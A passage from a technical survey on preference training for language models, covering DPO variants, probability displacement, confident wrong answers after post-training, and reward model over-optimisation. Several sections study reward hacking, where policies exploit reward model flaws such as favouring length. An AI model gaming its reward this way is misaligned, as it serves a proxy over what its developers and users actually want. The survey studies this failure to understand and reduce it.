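SLIME scores higher than DPO everywhere except on Arena-Hard with Llama, though the Arena-Hard differences are within or close to the margin of error. Without the anchor, the Gemma model's MT-Bench score drops from 6.15 to 5.21, about the same as DPO's, so the anchor seems to account for nearly all of the gain on that benchmark. But the anchor is also extra imitation training, on about twice as many examples as the imitation stage used. Showing that it helps by preventing displacement would require comparing SLIME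 with DPO run after the same amount of extra imitation training. Afanasyev and Iov attribute SimPO's score of 0.7 to falling probabilities, but they used one fixed setting per method, and a bad setting could also have produced that score.

Guo and colleagues remove the ambiguity without adding imitation. They show that DPO's loss, averaged over all possible pairs, splits into two parts. The first raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to how often people prefer it. The second keeps the implicit rewards of all responses close together, which holds the policy near the reference. Ordinary DPO computes the second part only on the labelled pairs, so that part has no effect when the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair fall together.

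Covering every possible response is impractical, so their method, PRO, treats all the unlabelled ones as a single response whose probability is whatever the labelled responses leave over. In the example at the start of this section, this leftover probability rises from 85% to 99%, while the chosen response's probability falls to a tenth of its former value. PRO's loss rules this out, because at its minimum the chosen response must have gained more, relative to the reference, than the unlabelled ones. If the prompt has only one pair, the chosen response's probability has to rise, since all the probabilities must sum to 1. Guo and colleagues report that PRO performs at least as well as DPO, and works even with 100 undesired examples for every desired one.

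### When a fall does no harm

Developers usually train the reference policy to imitate the chosen responses before preference training starts, so the chosen responses are roughly a sample of what the reference writes. The average of log(π/π_ref) over such a sample is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference. For example, suppose the reference writes two good answers with a probability of 50% each, and training moves the policy to 90% and 10%. The average log-probability of the two answers falls by 0.51, although the policy still writes only good answers.

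Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared this fall with win rates on Reddit summaries. As the chosen responses became less probable, win rates first rose and then dropped. Some fall is therefore part of normal improvement, and preventing it completely could limit how much the policy improves. The fall is more worrying when the chosen response is the ideal answer, such as a correct proof, or when the likely alternatives are dangerous.

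### Confident wrong answers

A policy's probabilities also measure its confidence. A system can pass a question to a person when the model gives its own answer a low probability, but this fails if the model gives wrong answers probabilities as high as right ones. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, gave about 22,000 factual questions to five base models and their post-trained versions. They counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Post-training multiplied the number of these answers by 10 to 35. In Qwen3-8B it rose from 50 to 1,768, while the total number of wrong answers rose by about 14%.

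Post-training includes imitation and sometimes reinforcement learning as well as preference training, and the chat format itself contributes to confident errors. Three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions when both received the same bare prompts. To test the role of the margin, Huang and colleagues capped its growth in DPO. The cap reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO when Mistral-7B was trained for several passes through the data, and scores on general reasoning tests stayed about the same. The cap does not take effect in ordinary training, so the result applies mainly to long runs.

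Soudry and colleagues found a version of this in earlier work, where an image network became more confident in its remaining mistakes during long training. For a network that only sorts photographs, this added confidence does not change the number of mistakes.

### The policy leaves the training data behind

A margin bound for a reward model covers new pairs from the same source as the training pairs. Reinforcement learning then changes the source, because the policy moves towards responses the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates.

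Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of the damage. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised policies against them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gold score followed

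d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, and

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

Here β measures how quickly over-optimisation sets in and is unrelated to DPO's β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the second curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. The researchers fitted this curve on n up to 1,000 and correctly predicted the gold score for n up to 60,000.

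Random errors in the reward model can't explain the decline. Suppose its score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing a response that scores 2 points above average then gains 1 point of true reward on average, so the noise halves the expected gain but doesn't reverse it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think the main cause is that optimisation leads the policy to produce responses unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

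Larger reward models and more training pairs gave higher gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence stopped the policy earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though this may depend on the settings.

The closest older method is probably Abbeel and Ng's, in which the training data change with the learner because each new policy becomes a negative example, though work on adversarial examples and shifted test data is also related. The modern equivalent is to collect new preferences on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate that k such rounds add β · d · log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later experiments by Wolf and colleagues that fit this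 pattern. Retraining slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the last.

The same survey reports that even a better reward model may not help. Some reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and on validation tasks these beat versions that give only the verdict. When researchers trained policies with both kinds, the advantage shrank and often reversed. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) treats it as well known that a reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs is distinct from the quality of the policy it trains.

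### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Methods such as DPO do not use a separate reward model, but they over-optimise too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β for each method. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference. When the constraint was loose, training often reached its best policy after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula for reinforcement learning, with the win rate in place of the gold score, fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

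IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two, as its fixed target would suggest. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately. Its implicit rewards also depended more on length than those of the larger models, but correcting for length did not remove the decline.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute this failure to underdetermination. The training pairs cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and many policies can achieve a low loss while putting their probability on responses outside the data. The policy can't be exploiting a separate reward model's mistakes, because these methods don't use one. In a toy problem with a single preference between two sequences, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. Ranking accuracy on the training pairs gives little warning of this, since it had no clear relationship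 with the win rate among models of the same size.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Reinforcement learning uses the size of reward differences as well as their order. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy has little to learn from, even if the model ranks those responses correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the spread of scores by the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses. This variance equals half the average squared difference in reward between two responses drawn at random from the policy, so it measures the size of margins regardless of which response is better.

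The table gives an invented example, with a policy that writes A, B and C equally often and almost never writes gibberish.

| Response | True reward | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gibberish | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The accurate model ranks every pair correctly, while the less accurate one swaps A and B. Both models' rewards span the full range from −1 to 1, but in the accurate model, nearly all of that range separates good text from gibberish. If each response has its own adjustable score and there is no KL penalty, the true reward at first rises 25 times as fast under the less accurate model.

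Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. They also prove, for policies with one adjustable score per response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast.

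In their main experiment, they used a strong reward model as the true reward and trained other reward models on its labels. The trained models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, instead of from UltraFeedback. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with little variance by squeezing the true rewards together without changing their order. They put all the models' rewards on the same scale before comparing them.

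| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, low variance | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect models worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations are rough because there were so few reward models.

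Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the fastest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. The best reward model also differed between policies, because the variance depends on each policy's outputs, so a single leaderboard can't show which reward model is best for every policy.

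The training algorithm can reduce the problem. GRPO, which DeepSeek used for its reasoning models, divides each reward by the standard deviation within its group of responses. In the invented example, this would enlarge the accurate model's tiny differences to a useful size. But with a real reward model, it would also enlarge the random errors among near-equal scores.

In metric learning, the closest parallel to low reward variance is a batch of easy triplets, which produce no gradient. Research on reward shaping, which changes a reward without changing the best policy, offers a closer parallel because it also compares rewards that agree on the goal. A larger target margin in the reward model's loss might not help, because it widens the gaps between training responses, and the policy may write quite different ones. In Razin, Wang and colleagues' experiment, all the trained reward models used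 the same loss, and replacing the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of the policy's own responses doubled the variance.
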